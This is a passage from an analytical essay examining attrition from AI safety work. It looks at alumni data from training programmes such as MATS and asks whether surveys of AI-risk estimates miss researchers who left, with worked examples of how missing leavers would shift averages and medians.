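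As in 2024, the analysis covered employers, funding, publications and how much credit MATS deserved. It did not include risk estimates or reasons for leaving.

MATS says in a recruitment advertisement that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in "AI safety/security", and another of its advertisements says the figure covers people who finished before 2025. Neither explains how MATS arrived at the figure. If MATS traced every alumnus, the lowest values in the table above are implausible. "Safety/security" is also a wider category than the alignment work counted in 2024, so the share in alignment could have fallen while the total stayed the same.

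The share of MATS alumni working on capabilities may be larger than the 1.4% found in the 2024 survey. In a later forum discussion, someone from the programme wrote that, in its career data over time, eight alumni work in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role. If 80% are in safety, that ratio puts 10% in capabilities, about seven times the survey figure. People in capabilities jobs may have skipped the survey, more alumni may have moved into such jobs since, or mixed jobs may have been classified differently in the two counts. The 1.4% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate at which MATS alumni go on to build AI.

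### Other training programmes

MATS is more open than most programmes. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that only two publish the response rate behind their claims about alumni. Without that rate, readers can't calculate bounds like those above. LASR Labs tells prospective applicants that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy jobs, told donors that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) had done the equivalent. Neither has published an impact report. ARENA, which teaches technical skills for safety research, does publish reports, and Thomas-Walters found that they give more modest figures and state their limitations.

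None of the 17 had compared its alumni with the applicants it turned away. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one, and checking who is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. Most of the data would come from LinkedIn and conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on survey responses. It would be a good way to measure departures from the field as well as the effect of the programmes. But a LinkedIn page can show that someone moved from a safety group to a product team, and it rarely shows whether they had come to see AI risk as lower before they moved.

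Christopher Clay has tried something similar without the comparison group. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and several in AI governance, and estimated that around 80% of the people were still working in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and subjective judgement, and calls it directional. Some of the people were still on a fellowship, so they had had little chance to leave the field.

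A larger difficulty is that many alumni don't list the fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimated that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. If they cover half, the true share still in safety is between 40% and 90%; if they cover a third, it is between 27% and 93%. One reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni while Clay had found 218. The reader suspected that many of the missing people had left AI and no longer listed a fellowship their new colleagues wouldn't recognise, which would make the 80% estimate too high. The reader also thought some senior safety researchers might have removed it to avoid unwanted messages, which would make the estimate too low.

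When a reader asked how many fellows had gone to frontier labs, Clay estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked at one outside an explicit safety team. Some of them may work on policy or security, so this is not a count of people in capabilities work. The dataset could also show what share of fellows remain in the field one, two or three years after finishing, but Clay left that analysis for someone else. Those shares matter most for measuring attrition, because a single snapshot mixes people who finished last month with people who finished four years ago.

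BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, compared how many participants were working on AI safety at two dates. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course impact* counts 18 of 342 participants as working on AI safety when they were accepted. For the later count, staff searched participants' online profiles and sent out a survey in January 2024, and they found 123 (36%) working on it roughly full-time. The net gain of 105 people could hide departures, since the original 18 might all have stayed while 105 others joined, or all have left while 123 joined. Neither count includes people who entered after the course and quit before 2024. BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but that figure doesn't measure how many later leave.

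AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment by Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research. Yagudin was an alumnus of the camp, as they disclose in their report. They warn that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to have entered the field through it might have done so anyway. The same caution applies to departures, because a programme that selects enthusiasts will have high retention for a while even if it teaches them nothing.

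The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed its headhunting from the employer's side and counted 15 cases in which an organisation hired a candidate it was not otherwise considering. The count does not show how many of those people are still in the job.

Some of the evidence is not public. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Thomas-Walters in a reply that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had done several detailed but unpublished investigations of the programme's impact, and that MATS was working on an updated analysis. ML4Good, which runs training camps, said the audit had prompted it to release an assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment gives a response rate and includes an attempt to extrapolate to the alumni who didn't answer. Most of the other figures lack that extrapolation.

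### How many people leave effective altruism

Effective altruists have studied departures from their movement for longer. Many safety workers come from the movement, so its data give some indirect evidence about why committed people drift away. But leaving the movement is different from leaving AI safety. A researcher who decides that AI is fairly safe and takes a job in global health is still an effective altruist, so the movement's retention figures will count that person as retained. The figures will record a loss when a safety researcher leaves the movement out of dislike for effective altruists, even if that researcher keeps the same job.

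An analysis of the movement's 2018 survey estimated how long people stay, partly by checking whether the same email addresses reappeared from one year to the next. Some of the apparent leavers had probably just changed their email address. One reader summarised the result as 40% leaving after a few years. Another suggested that people might have stopped taking the survey, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Giving What We Can, which asks its members to confirm each year that they are keeping their donation pledge, had seen a similar drop.

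The analyst guessed that most reasons were mundane: people graduate, have children, move town, get busy or become interested in something else. People who have left are hard to reach, so this was only a guess. If it is right, much of the attrition in AI safety probably has nothing to do with AI either.

### Reasons reported by other people

Ben West, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, looked into the reasons by asking people who ought to know. West, in *Retention in EA*, describes calls of 30 to 60 minutes with about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups outside universities, whom colleagues and other interviewees had recommended. West was interested in highly engaged members, such as people who had chosen a career largely on the movement's principles, and thought there were 1,500 to 2,500 of them in the world. The interviewees named these reasons for leaving without prompting:

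| Reason | Interviewees who named it |
|---|---|
| Could not find a way to contribute | 11 |
| Cultural fit, disagreement over causes, or conflict with other people | 9 |
| A major life event, such as moving or having a child | 7 |
| Burnout or mental health | 5 |

When a reader asked what the second group included, West replied that five people had mentioned cultural fit, four interpersonal conflict and only one disagreement over causes. Disagreement over causes is the closest the interviews come to a changed view of AI risk, but the category is broad. It would include someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than the movement supposes, as well as someone who thinks animals deserve more attention.

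The low count is modest evidence that such disagreements seldom led people to leave the movement before 2021. The interviewees were describing other people, so their answers are C-grade evidence on the scale used earlier for individual cases. A group organiser would notice when a member moved away or had a baby, but might never hear that a member was slowly losing confidence in the arguments for AI risk. Several interviewees also said that people rarely leave for just one reason.

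A member of the movement's survey team pointed West to a larger set of second-hand reports. In the 2019 EA Survey, 27% of the 1,553 people who answered the question knew someone who had been engaged in effective altruism but no longer was. Respondents could choose several reasons for the departure, and the most common were a lack of interest in the movement's ideas (31%), bad experiences with other members (30%), a lack of concrete opportunities (28%) and a lack of like-minded friends (25%). None of these concerned a changed view of a particular cause. Respondents were much more likely to say they didn't know the reason when the person who left had been among the most engaged. Those people most resemble professional safety researchers, so second-hand reports are least informative about the departures most relevant here.

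### What people said about their own interest

The 2019 survey also asked people about their own interest in effective altruism. Of 1,934 respondents, 43% said it had grown over the past year and 18% said it had fallen. Analysts sorted each written explanation into a single category. Among those whose interest had fallen, 17.7% said they had become busier, 11.7% mentioned cause preferences and 9.7% felt they were getting less and less out of being involved.

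The 11.7% represents only about 33 respondents, if those whose interest had fallen explained themselves as often as everyone else whose interest had changed. The analysts report that these respondents often said the movement was uninteresting to anyone who did not share its main priorities, or that a single cause had come to dominate it. Someone who had stopped worrying about AI could have given either answer, but so could someone who had cared about malaria all along.

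Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* has more direct data on changes of mind. Of 1,944 respondents, 42% favoured a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined effective altruism. Of the 784 who named their earlier cause, 57% named global poverty and 11% named climate change. At most the remaining 32%, about 250 people, could have started with AI risk, and that group also includes everyone who started with animal welfare, mental health or any other cause.

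The survey had no question about which cause people had switched to, so the analysts inferred it from other answers. Among people who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, reducing risks from AI was now the most common top priority, though well under half chose it. When respondents had to choose one broad cause, 53% of those who had switched chose the long-term future, which covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Of the people who chose global poverty, 84% had never changed cause, so at most 16% could have come from AI. The true share must be lower, because some came from other causes.

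Among effective altruists who still took the survey in 2019, few had switched from AI to global poverty. The survey doesn't show whether those who switched had changed their estimates of AI risk. Someone may move from poverty to AI because an argument about future generations persuades them, then move back when they no longer accept it, without ever changing how likely they think a catastrophe is. The survey also predates the language models that have since made some researchers more hopeful and others more worried.

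### "Too much focus on AI"

A later survey of the movement had a category that mentioned AI by name. Between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, about a year after the collapse of FTX, 398 people answered questions about their satisfaction with the community. Over the previous year, 39% had become less engaged, 29% had become more engaged, and 4.3% had stopped working on any of the movement's projects. Many respondents had taken an earlier survey and agreed to hear about new ones. They were more satisfied than those who came by other routes, mainly the Effective Altruism Forum. The analysts acknowledged that people who had cut their ties altogether were unlikely to answer.

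The survey invited all respondents to give reasons for being dissatisfied, and 304 did. Of these, 22% cited the way the community ranks causes as a very important reason, 20% cited its leadership, and 16% (about 49 people) cited an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. The last group mostly overlaps with the first, so the two percentages can't be added together. The analysts sorted the answers by subject of complaint, and a complaint about focus is a judgement about how the community divides its money and attention.

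People who write in a survey that effective altruism concentrates too much on AI have not necessarily come to see AI as less dangerous. Suppose three people give this answer. The first used to put the chance of catastrophe from AI this century at 20% and now puts it at 1%. The second still says 20% but thinks the movement already has more money for AI safety than it can spend well. The third has always said 1% and joined to fight malaria. All three answers belong in the same category, though only the first person has come to see AI as less dangerous, and that person may never have worked on AI safety.

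## Checking whether surveys of risk beliefs include people who left

Alumni surveys record where people work but seldom what they believe. Researchers who survey beliefs about AI risk have asked thousands of people how likely a catastrophe is, but hardly ever what they used to work on. Newspapers report the average answers as expert opinion, so readers need to know whether they include experts who stopped worrying and left.

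### Four questions for any published figure

A reader can put the same four questions to any survey of risk beliefs:

1. Who could receive an invitation?
2. Would someone who had left safety work still be on that list?
3. Did the researchers ask about past safety work?
4. Did they ask for an earlier risk estimate, or for a reason why it had changed?

The answers to the first two questions show whether leavers' views can count towards the average, and the answers to the other two show whether anyone can identify those views afterwards. A survey could include leavers in the right proportion and still be useless for counting departures, because no one can tell their answers from everyone else's.

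Suppose two interpretability researchers, Ana and Ben, each cut their estimate of AI risk from 20% to 2% and resign for that reason. Ana joins an AI company and keeps publishing at machine-learning conferences, while Ben goes to work for a malaria charity. Surveys that recruit authors from those conferences can still reach Ana but will probably miss Ben.

### Authors of machine-learning papers

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, which also interviewed four optimists around 2019. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. Almost all of the invitations offered $50.

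The researchers gave random groups of respondents different versions of a question about extinction. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and also 5% when it covered only the next 100 years. The median was 10% when the question asked about people's inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the third median should have been no higher than the first. If wording alone can double a median, someone who says 10% in one survey and 5% in another hasn't necessarily changed their mind.

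Ana could be among the 2,778 respondents if she had a paper at a venue and in a year the survey covered. Ben would drop off the invitation list soon after his last paper. Policy staff, field-builders, and researchers who publish mainly on forums may never have been on it, so the survey would miss them both before and after they left.

Two of the questions come close to asking about past safety work. One was about which area of AI respondents had worked in the longest. The other was about how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose the top answer, that this had been a particular interest of theirs. Ana would probably choose it, but so would a current safety researcher. People who had thought about these impacts a lot or a great deal gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little.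 Grace and colleagues warn that worry may make people think about the subject. Any leavers like Ana are also in the group that had thought more about it, and nobody can separate their low estimates from the rest of that group's.

A table in the same paper shows a much wider gap, with 71% of the more thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the less thoughtful group. The medians are safer to use, because these percentages are hard to reconcile with the overall result, in which 38% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. For both to be right, only about 3% of the people between the two groups could have given it that high a chance.

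AI Impacts has repeated the survey, so its averages can be compared over time. From 2022 to 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the median didn't fall and answers to the extinction questions hardly changed. An average can fall because people change their minds or because different people answer, and the 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two. To find individual changes of mind, researchers have to link each person's answers across surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions two studies that did this with people who had taken the 2016 survey. This method could show that Ana's estimate had fallen only if she answered both times, and it wouldn't show why she changed jobs.

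A smaller survey did include a label for safety researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) responded. Most of those invited had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. The main result, that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, is therefore a level of agreement and not a probability.

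Field asked people what they were currently working on, so Ana would count as an industry engineer. Counting her as a safety researcher instead could noticeably change the comparison, because that group was tiny. Its average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 1.57, compared with 3.57 for industry respondents. If Ana had answered 4, including her with the safety researchers would have raised their average to 1.88. Her leaving therefore makes safety researchers look more united and further from industry, even though nobody's opinion changes when she moves.

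Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety ideas, and concluded that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. Departures could partly explain this pattern. If people who know the arguments well and reject them tend to leave and stop answering such surveys, most of the well-informed people who remain will be worried. Ana is well informed and unworried, but nothing in the survey would identify her as a former insider.

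Field did measure changes of opinion, by having people rate the statements before and after reading a short passage about AI. But this measures the effect of a few minutes' reading, which is very different from a change of mind that leads someone to quit.

### The dispute over who answers

Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions because many took the perspective of "AI-doomers". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because it came from strangers. She thought such surveys attract junior people and people who want to be heard. A forum commenter thought a 15%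 response rate was too low to show what AI researchers in general believe, and noted that some leading medical journals expect at least 60%.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Recipients could have learned more from the researchers' names or from links to earlier surveys, but extinction didn't come up until the third page of questions. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5%. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more eager than others to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much.

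Her team also looked up public information on 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as likely to answer as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, concludes that most groups responded at similar rates. That conclusion fits the industry figure poorly, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median, 10%, so more of them would, if anything, have made the results more pessimistic.

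In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the results, Paul Christiano estimated how large the bias could be. Roughly 40% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similarly bad. He calculated that if such people were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. The exact figure is 18%, because in a group of 100, the 18 worried people would count as 54 against the 82 others, or about 40% of the total. Christiano thought a threefold difference was implausibly large for an invitation that didn't mention risk. A ratio of 1.5, closer to the differences the team measured between groups, would put the true share at 31%.

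Grace's best evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't be the reason for the headline figure. Indifferent researchers may have deleted the survey email, but the critics haven't shown that this happened often enough to change the main result.

None of this settles whether the survey missed people who left safety work. The people who had hardly thought about the subject are a good test group for Grace's purpose because they have no strong interest in AI risk, but that also rules out almost every former safety researcher. Her team compared respondents with non-respondents by gender, region, career stage, citations and sector, but not by past safety work. The low response from industry suggests that people in Ana's position may be under-represented, though she might recognise AI Impacts and answer out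 of old interest.

Ben's opinion is missing because he was never invited, and it would still be missing if everyone on the list had answered. Higher payments, more reminders and vaguer invitations can reduce non-response only among people already on the list.

### Surveys of people who work on safety

Surveys of the field itself include far more safety researchers, but no longer include them once they leave. AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!* announced an anonymous questionnaire on a forum and offered a donation to an alignment organisation for each completed copy. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that about 125 alignment researchers took part. Because the call was open, there was no list of invited people from which to calculate a response rate. The published results cover demographics, personality and opinions about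 the field, but give no headline probability of catastrophe.

One commenter expected an unfamiliar for-profit company to put many researchers off, leaving a sample of people who were less involved and valued their time less. AE Studio defended the sample by pointing to the organisations represented and the number of funded researchers. Both arguments were about how well the survey covered the current field. Ben would have had little reason to open a survey addressed to alignment researchers. Respondents said how involved they were in alignment, but AE Studio saw that question as a way to separate alignment researchers from others, and low involvement could mean that someone had left, just arrived or never joined.

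McLean's 17 interviews went into more depth. McLean chose people for their seniority, their diversity of background and opinion, and how easy they were to find. Everyone McLean approached already partly accepted the risk, so the interviews leave out anyone who has come to think it negligible, even if they still work in the field. They do include at least one person with a low estimate, Nora Belrose, who put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme and permanent inequality, which she put at around 5%. McLean charted individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe but gave no group average. The standard questions covered the future of AI, what to do about it and the community's mistakes, but not interviewees' earlier estimates.

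One of the 17 was Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job in December 2025. The interviews ended in February 2024, when he was still working in safety. Asking him the same questions again would let researchers compare his views before and after he left without relying on his memory. They could do the same with any survey that recorded respondents' names, if the respondents can still be contacted, but not with an anonymous one like AE Studio's.

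An older survey, which McLean recommends and lists with a sample size of 135, asked experts which kinds of existential catastrophe from AI would be most likely if one occurred. It would therefore poorly detect lower risk estimates, even among people who answered it. Suppose Ana used to divide her 20% risk equally between a violent takeover and a gradual loss of control, and now divides her 2% the same way. She would give the same answers even though her estimate fell tenfold. The survey's definition of existential catastrophe also covered catastrophes that people could have avoided by using more AI as well as less, so it doesn't match the usual meaning of p(doom).

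A newer survey produced a much higher figure than the one for AI authors. In February 2026, attendees of an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which is higher than Belrose's estimate. The organisers warned that the group probably leans towards people who already think these risks deserve attention, and one critic thought it represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Because the event was for leaders in the field, Ana and Ben would be unlikely to be invited.

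The averages of 25% at the summit and 5% among AI authors don't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from selection. People who study a danger closely may understand it better, but their average could also be higher because worried people are more likely to enter the field and less worried people are more likely to leave.

### Leavers who remain effective altruists

Ben is more likely to appear in surveys of effective altruism, as long as he still takes part in the movement. But the 2024 EA Survey asked people to rate causes, and those ratings depend on much more than the probability of disaster.

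AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also covers a questionnaire for effective altruists, sent out alongside its survey of alignment researchers. About 250 people answered it, most of whom spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. A member of the EA Survey's team objected that this conflicted with the EA Survey's much larger samples, in which AI risk rated well ahead of animal welfare. AE Studio replied that its respondents had rated how promising each cause was, whereas the EA Survey's respondents had rated how much priority each should receive.

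The disagreement matters for anyone looking for people who left, because a change of questionnaire can easily look like a change of mind. If Ben rated AI highly in one survey and lower in the other, the difference would not show that his view had changed. Even consistent ratings would not identify him as a former safety researcher. The 2019 EA Survey came closer by asking which cause people had favoured when they joined, but their answers don't show whether they worked in AI safety or how high they thought the risk was.

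### A panel that follows the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the survey with the most suitable design. It has surveyed the same panel every month since June 2025, including 339 experts. Murphy and colleagues drew these experts from highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. Their breakdown by field lists 280 participants from a pool of 4,013, or about 7%. About 11% of policy specialists took part, compared with 3.5% of people in industry, where Ana now works.

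Respondents to the ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026, were asked whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the median expert's estimate at 2% by 2100 if AI advances slowly until 2030, and 10% if it advances rapidly. These figures aren't comparable with the 5% from AI authors, because killing a tenth of humanity falls well short of extinction, and a peaceful loss of human control would not count. They also show that a person's overall estimate can fall because they come to expect slower progress, even if they still think rapid progress would be just as dangerous.

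The institute also checks how many experts have links to effective altruism or AI safety, so that they don't have too much influence on the results. It counts anyone who works on AI safety, endorses or identifies with the movement, or has ever had funding ties to it, personally or through an employer. By this definition, 14.3% of the people on the original list are affiliated. Ana would probably count because of her old job, so this is the closest any of the surveys comes to recording past safety work. But it groups her with current safety researchers, and with people who never did safety work but whose employer once received a grant.

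Murphy and colleagues then weight the answers so that affiliated people make up the same share of the results as of the original list. They also weight by several other traits, such as age and education, and find that the weighting makes little difference. Weighting can correct for having too many affiliated people in the panel, but not for having too many stayers and too few leavers among them, because it treats all affiliated people alike.

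The panel follows the same people from month to month, so it could record a departure as it happens. If Ana had joined while she was still in safety research and kept answering after she left, her forecasts would show whether her estimate fell before or after the move. Even Ben could stay on the panel after moving to the charity, although he would no longer qualify for a new invitation. Participants also explain their forecasts in writing, so some may already have explained a change of mind. The first repeated question, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was about AI's effect on society by 2040, not about catastrophe.

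The panel is small for this purpose. If 14.3% of the 339 experts are affiliated, that is about 48 people, many of whom may never have done safety work. Even if one in ten of the 48 left safety work each year, there would be only about five departures a year, counting all reasons for leaving. The panel also started too late to include pre-departure estimates from anyone who left before the summer of 2025.

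Another recent project, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from around the world using the Delphi method, in which people see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged which AI risks matter most, how severe they could become and who should deal with them. A Delphi study can record only the changes of opinion that happen between its rounds.

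### How the surveys compare

None of these surveys records people leaving safety work because they lowered their estimate of AI risk. Most would miss Ben altogether, and those that could include Ana would not show that she left because she was less worried. The lack of such cases in the results is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

| Survey | Who could be invited | Would a leaver still be on the list? | Past safety work | Earlier estimate or reason for a change |
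|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Recent authors at six AI venues | Only if still publishing there | Not asked; asked about past thought on the subject | No |
| Severin Field, 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus students and safety fellows | Only if still in machine learning | Current work only | Only before and after a short reading |
| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | Anyone who saw the open call to alignment researchers | Could answer, but had little reason to | Level of involvement in alignment | None reported |
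| McLean, 2023–24 | Safety experts who at least partly accepted the risk | Unlikely | Not a standard question | No |
| Survey of existential risk scenarios | Experts on AI risk | Only if still considered an expert | None reported | None reported; asked what would go wrong |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Unlikely | None reported | None reported |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Effective altruists | Yes, if still in the movement | Current work | None reported; rated causes, not risk |
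| Murphy and colleagues, since 2025 | Prominent experts in four fields | Yes, if already on the panel or still prominent in AI | Only within a broad label that includes past funding ties | Repeats some questions and collects reasons for forecasts, not for leaving |

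## Estimating the effect of missing leavers and recording departures

Nobody has measured how many people have left AI safety or how their risk estimates compare with those of the people who stayed. But we can calculate how many leavers, with what estimates, would change a survey's result.

### How far missing leavers can shift an average

Take an invented field in which 100 stayers put the risk at 20% on average and ten leavers put it at 3%. The average for everyone who has done the work weights each group by its size:

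overall average = (stayers × stayers' average + leavers × leavers' average) ÷ (stayers + leavers)

If 100 stayers average 20% and 10 leavers average 3%, the combined average is (100 × 20 + 10 × 3) ÷ 110, or 18.5%. A survey of stayers alone would therefore be only about 1.5 points too high, even though the leavers disagree strongly with their former colleagues. Bringing the average down to 15% would take about 42 leavers at 3%, or 30% of everyone who ever did the work.

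*Teacher Attrition and Mobility* (Taie and Lewis, 2023) reports that 8% of American public school teachers left the profession between one school year and the next. At that rate, a group of safety workers would lose 30% of its members in a little over four years, but they would leave for many different reasons. If only ten of the 42 leavers had lowered their risk estimates to 3% and the other 32 still averaged 20%, the average for the whole original group, including those who stayed, would be 18.8%.

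Other people leave because they have grown more pessimistic. The table adds ten invented leavers who put the risk at 80%.

| People included | Number | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers at 20% | 100 | 20.0% |
| Stayers and 10 leavers at 3% | 110 | 18.5% |
| Stayers and 42 leavers at 3% | 142 | 15.0% |
| Stayers, 42 leavers at 3% and 10 leavers at 80% | 152 | 19.3% |
| Stayers and 10 leavers at 80% | 110 | 25.5% |

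A pessimist at 80% is 60 points above the stayers' average, while an optimist at 3% is only 17 points below it. Each pessimist therefore cancels about three and a half optimists, and twelve would cancel all 42. The direction of the bias depends on who else left, so adjusting a published average for the optimists alone can't correct it.

Missing leavers can skew small surveys of the field much more than large surveys of computer scientists. The 59 people who shared their answers at the summit of safety leaders in February 2026 gave a mean of 34%. Adding 49 leavers at 3% would lower that to 20%. The 2,778 machine-learning authors whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, and adding 300 leavers at 3% would lower that only to 8.4%.

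Many surveys report a median. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can stay the same as many leavers are added and then fall suddenly. Suppose nine stayers answer 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80%. Their median is 10% and their mean is 23.6%. Adding three leavers at 1, 2 and 3% lowers the median to 7.5% and the mean to 18.2%. The mean falls a little with each leaver, but the median falls only with the third. A fourth leaver at 3% would lower it to 5%.

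The median also doesn't reflect how extreme the leavers' estimates are. If all three had said one in a million, the median would still be 7.5%. If three pessimists at 80, 90 and 95% had left as well, the median of all 15 people would return to its starting value of 10%, while the mean would have risen to 32.2%. If a survey team publishes the individual answers without names, readers can check how much the median and the mean each depend on a few people.

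### Whether leavers' estimates should count

These calculations give a leaver's estimate the same weight as a stayer's. One reason is that leavers knew the arguments well enough to work on the problem and no longer have a safety career to protect. This also applies to people who left in despair, so anyone who counts the optimists for this reason has to count the pessimists too.

However, leavers' knowledge goes out of date, and a new employer may give them a stake in the question. These two objections seldom both apply strongly to the same person. Ana, the invented researcher who joined an AI company, still follows the evidence but now has a motive to think AI is safe. Ben, who went to the malaria charity, has no such motive, but he knows less about current models each year. People who stay in AI safety have a motive to think AI is dangerous.

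Sociologists of religion have similarly argued over the accounts of people who left new religious movements. Bryan Wilson, in *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, distrusted these accounts because people who leave have to justify both joining and leaving. According to The Religious Studies Project's *A Response to George Chryssides on “Changing Your Story”*, Wilson thought such accounts entirely invalid, whereas James Beckford treated them as material to interpret, not simply as facts. Kent and Swanson (2017) checked Wilson's view against two court cases between former members and the groups they had left. They judged most of the former members' information credible and found that current members often lied.

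Kent and Swanson's advice to examine both sides equally closely applies here too, even though there are only two cases and a court can check what happened inside a group far more easily than anyone can check a probability of catastrophe. A survey team that asks leavers about their new employers should also ask stayers how much of their income depends on safety funding.

James Lewis reports in *Member versus Ex-member Profiles* that former members who held the standard negative view of cults tended to have had more contact with the anti-cult movement. That contact may have changed their minds, or people who already felt hostile may have sought it out. It is similarly unclear whether people who join AI companies change their views there or already held them.

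No evidence settles how much weight a leaver's estimate deserves. With the 100 stayers and 42 optimists above, the average is 15% if leavers get full weight, 17% if they get half weight, and 20% if they get none. A survey team would do better to report stayers and leavers separately, with the size of each group, how long ago the leavers left, and what sort of employer they joined. Readers could then choose their own weights and see disagreement that a single average hides. The combined figure of 19.3% in the table is close to the stayers' average of 20%, even though 52 people had left and they disagreed sharply with one another.

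### How many leavers answer in other professions

Leavers can be reported separately only if they answer the survey. Among the professional surveys considered here, the highest response rate came from following up people who had answered an earlier round. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) surveys teachers and then contacts a sample of the respondents a year later, whether or not they still teach. Taie and Lewis report that about 80% of a sample of roughly 10,300 responded. Teachers who quit stay on the list, and researchers can link each person's new answers to the old ones. The survey plan, NCES's *Follow-up Surveys to the 2020-21 National Teacher and Principal Survey (NTPS)*, included cash payments and repeated contact by post, email and telephone.

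Surveys that approach people by email alone get much lower response rates. IARSS, an association of regional school superintendents in Illinois, emailed more than 26,000 current and former educators for *Educator Working Conditions* (2022) and received valid answers from 13%. The General Medical Council, Britain's medical regulator, tried to reach everyone who had practised in the UK within the previous 15 years and had since stopped. The methods annex to its *Completing the Picture Survey* (2021) gives a usable response rate of 20.3%, but that excludes the 25,836 emails, of about 90,600, that never arrived. The 13,158 usable answers are 14% of the 91,313 doctors the council wanted to hear from.

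Response rates can still be low when people are asked as they leave. Sandwell and West Birmingham Hospitals' *Exit Survey Feedback* (2021) reports that nine of 47 people who left within two years of joining responded. *Testing job wellbeing indicators among community behavioral health workers* reports that 35 of 61 leavers at an American mental health organisation answered an exit survey that staff had helped to write.

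If 80% of people responded, the true share who left because they lowered their estimate of AI risk could lie anywhere within a range of 20 percentage points, by the same calculation used earlier for the MATS alumni. The range would be 86 points if 14% responded.

Weighting can correct some of the bias caused by people who don't respond. General practitioners made up 31% of the doctors who answered the General Medical Council but 17% of those it was studying, so its analysts gave less weight to answers from over-represented groups. They warned that no weighting removes every bias. In AI safety, adjusting for age or employer would not help much if people who had stopped worrying about AI no longer opened emails about it.

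### How frank they are

Leavers who do answer often hold something back. König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, cite a 1969 comparison in which the reasons people gave in exit interviews agreed only weakly with those they gave in a later questionnaire. Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988), in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews*, describe a similar result among professional staff. Over three successive years, the mix of reasons managers heard in exit interviews did not correlate significantly with the mix in a questionnaire the personnel department mailed afterwards.

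For *The Effectiveness of Exit Interviews in Reducing Employee Turnover*, Johns interviewed ten people who were leaving a publishing firm in Sydney. One hoped for a reference from his manager, another thought she might want to come back, and all ten were concerned about the effect on colleagues who were staying. AI safety is a small field in which a former colleague may later review a grant application, so people leaving it probably feel the same worries more strongly.

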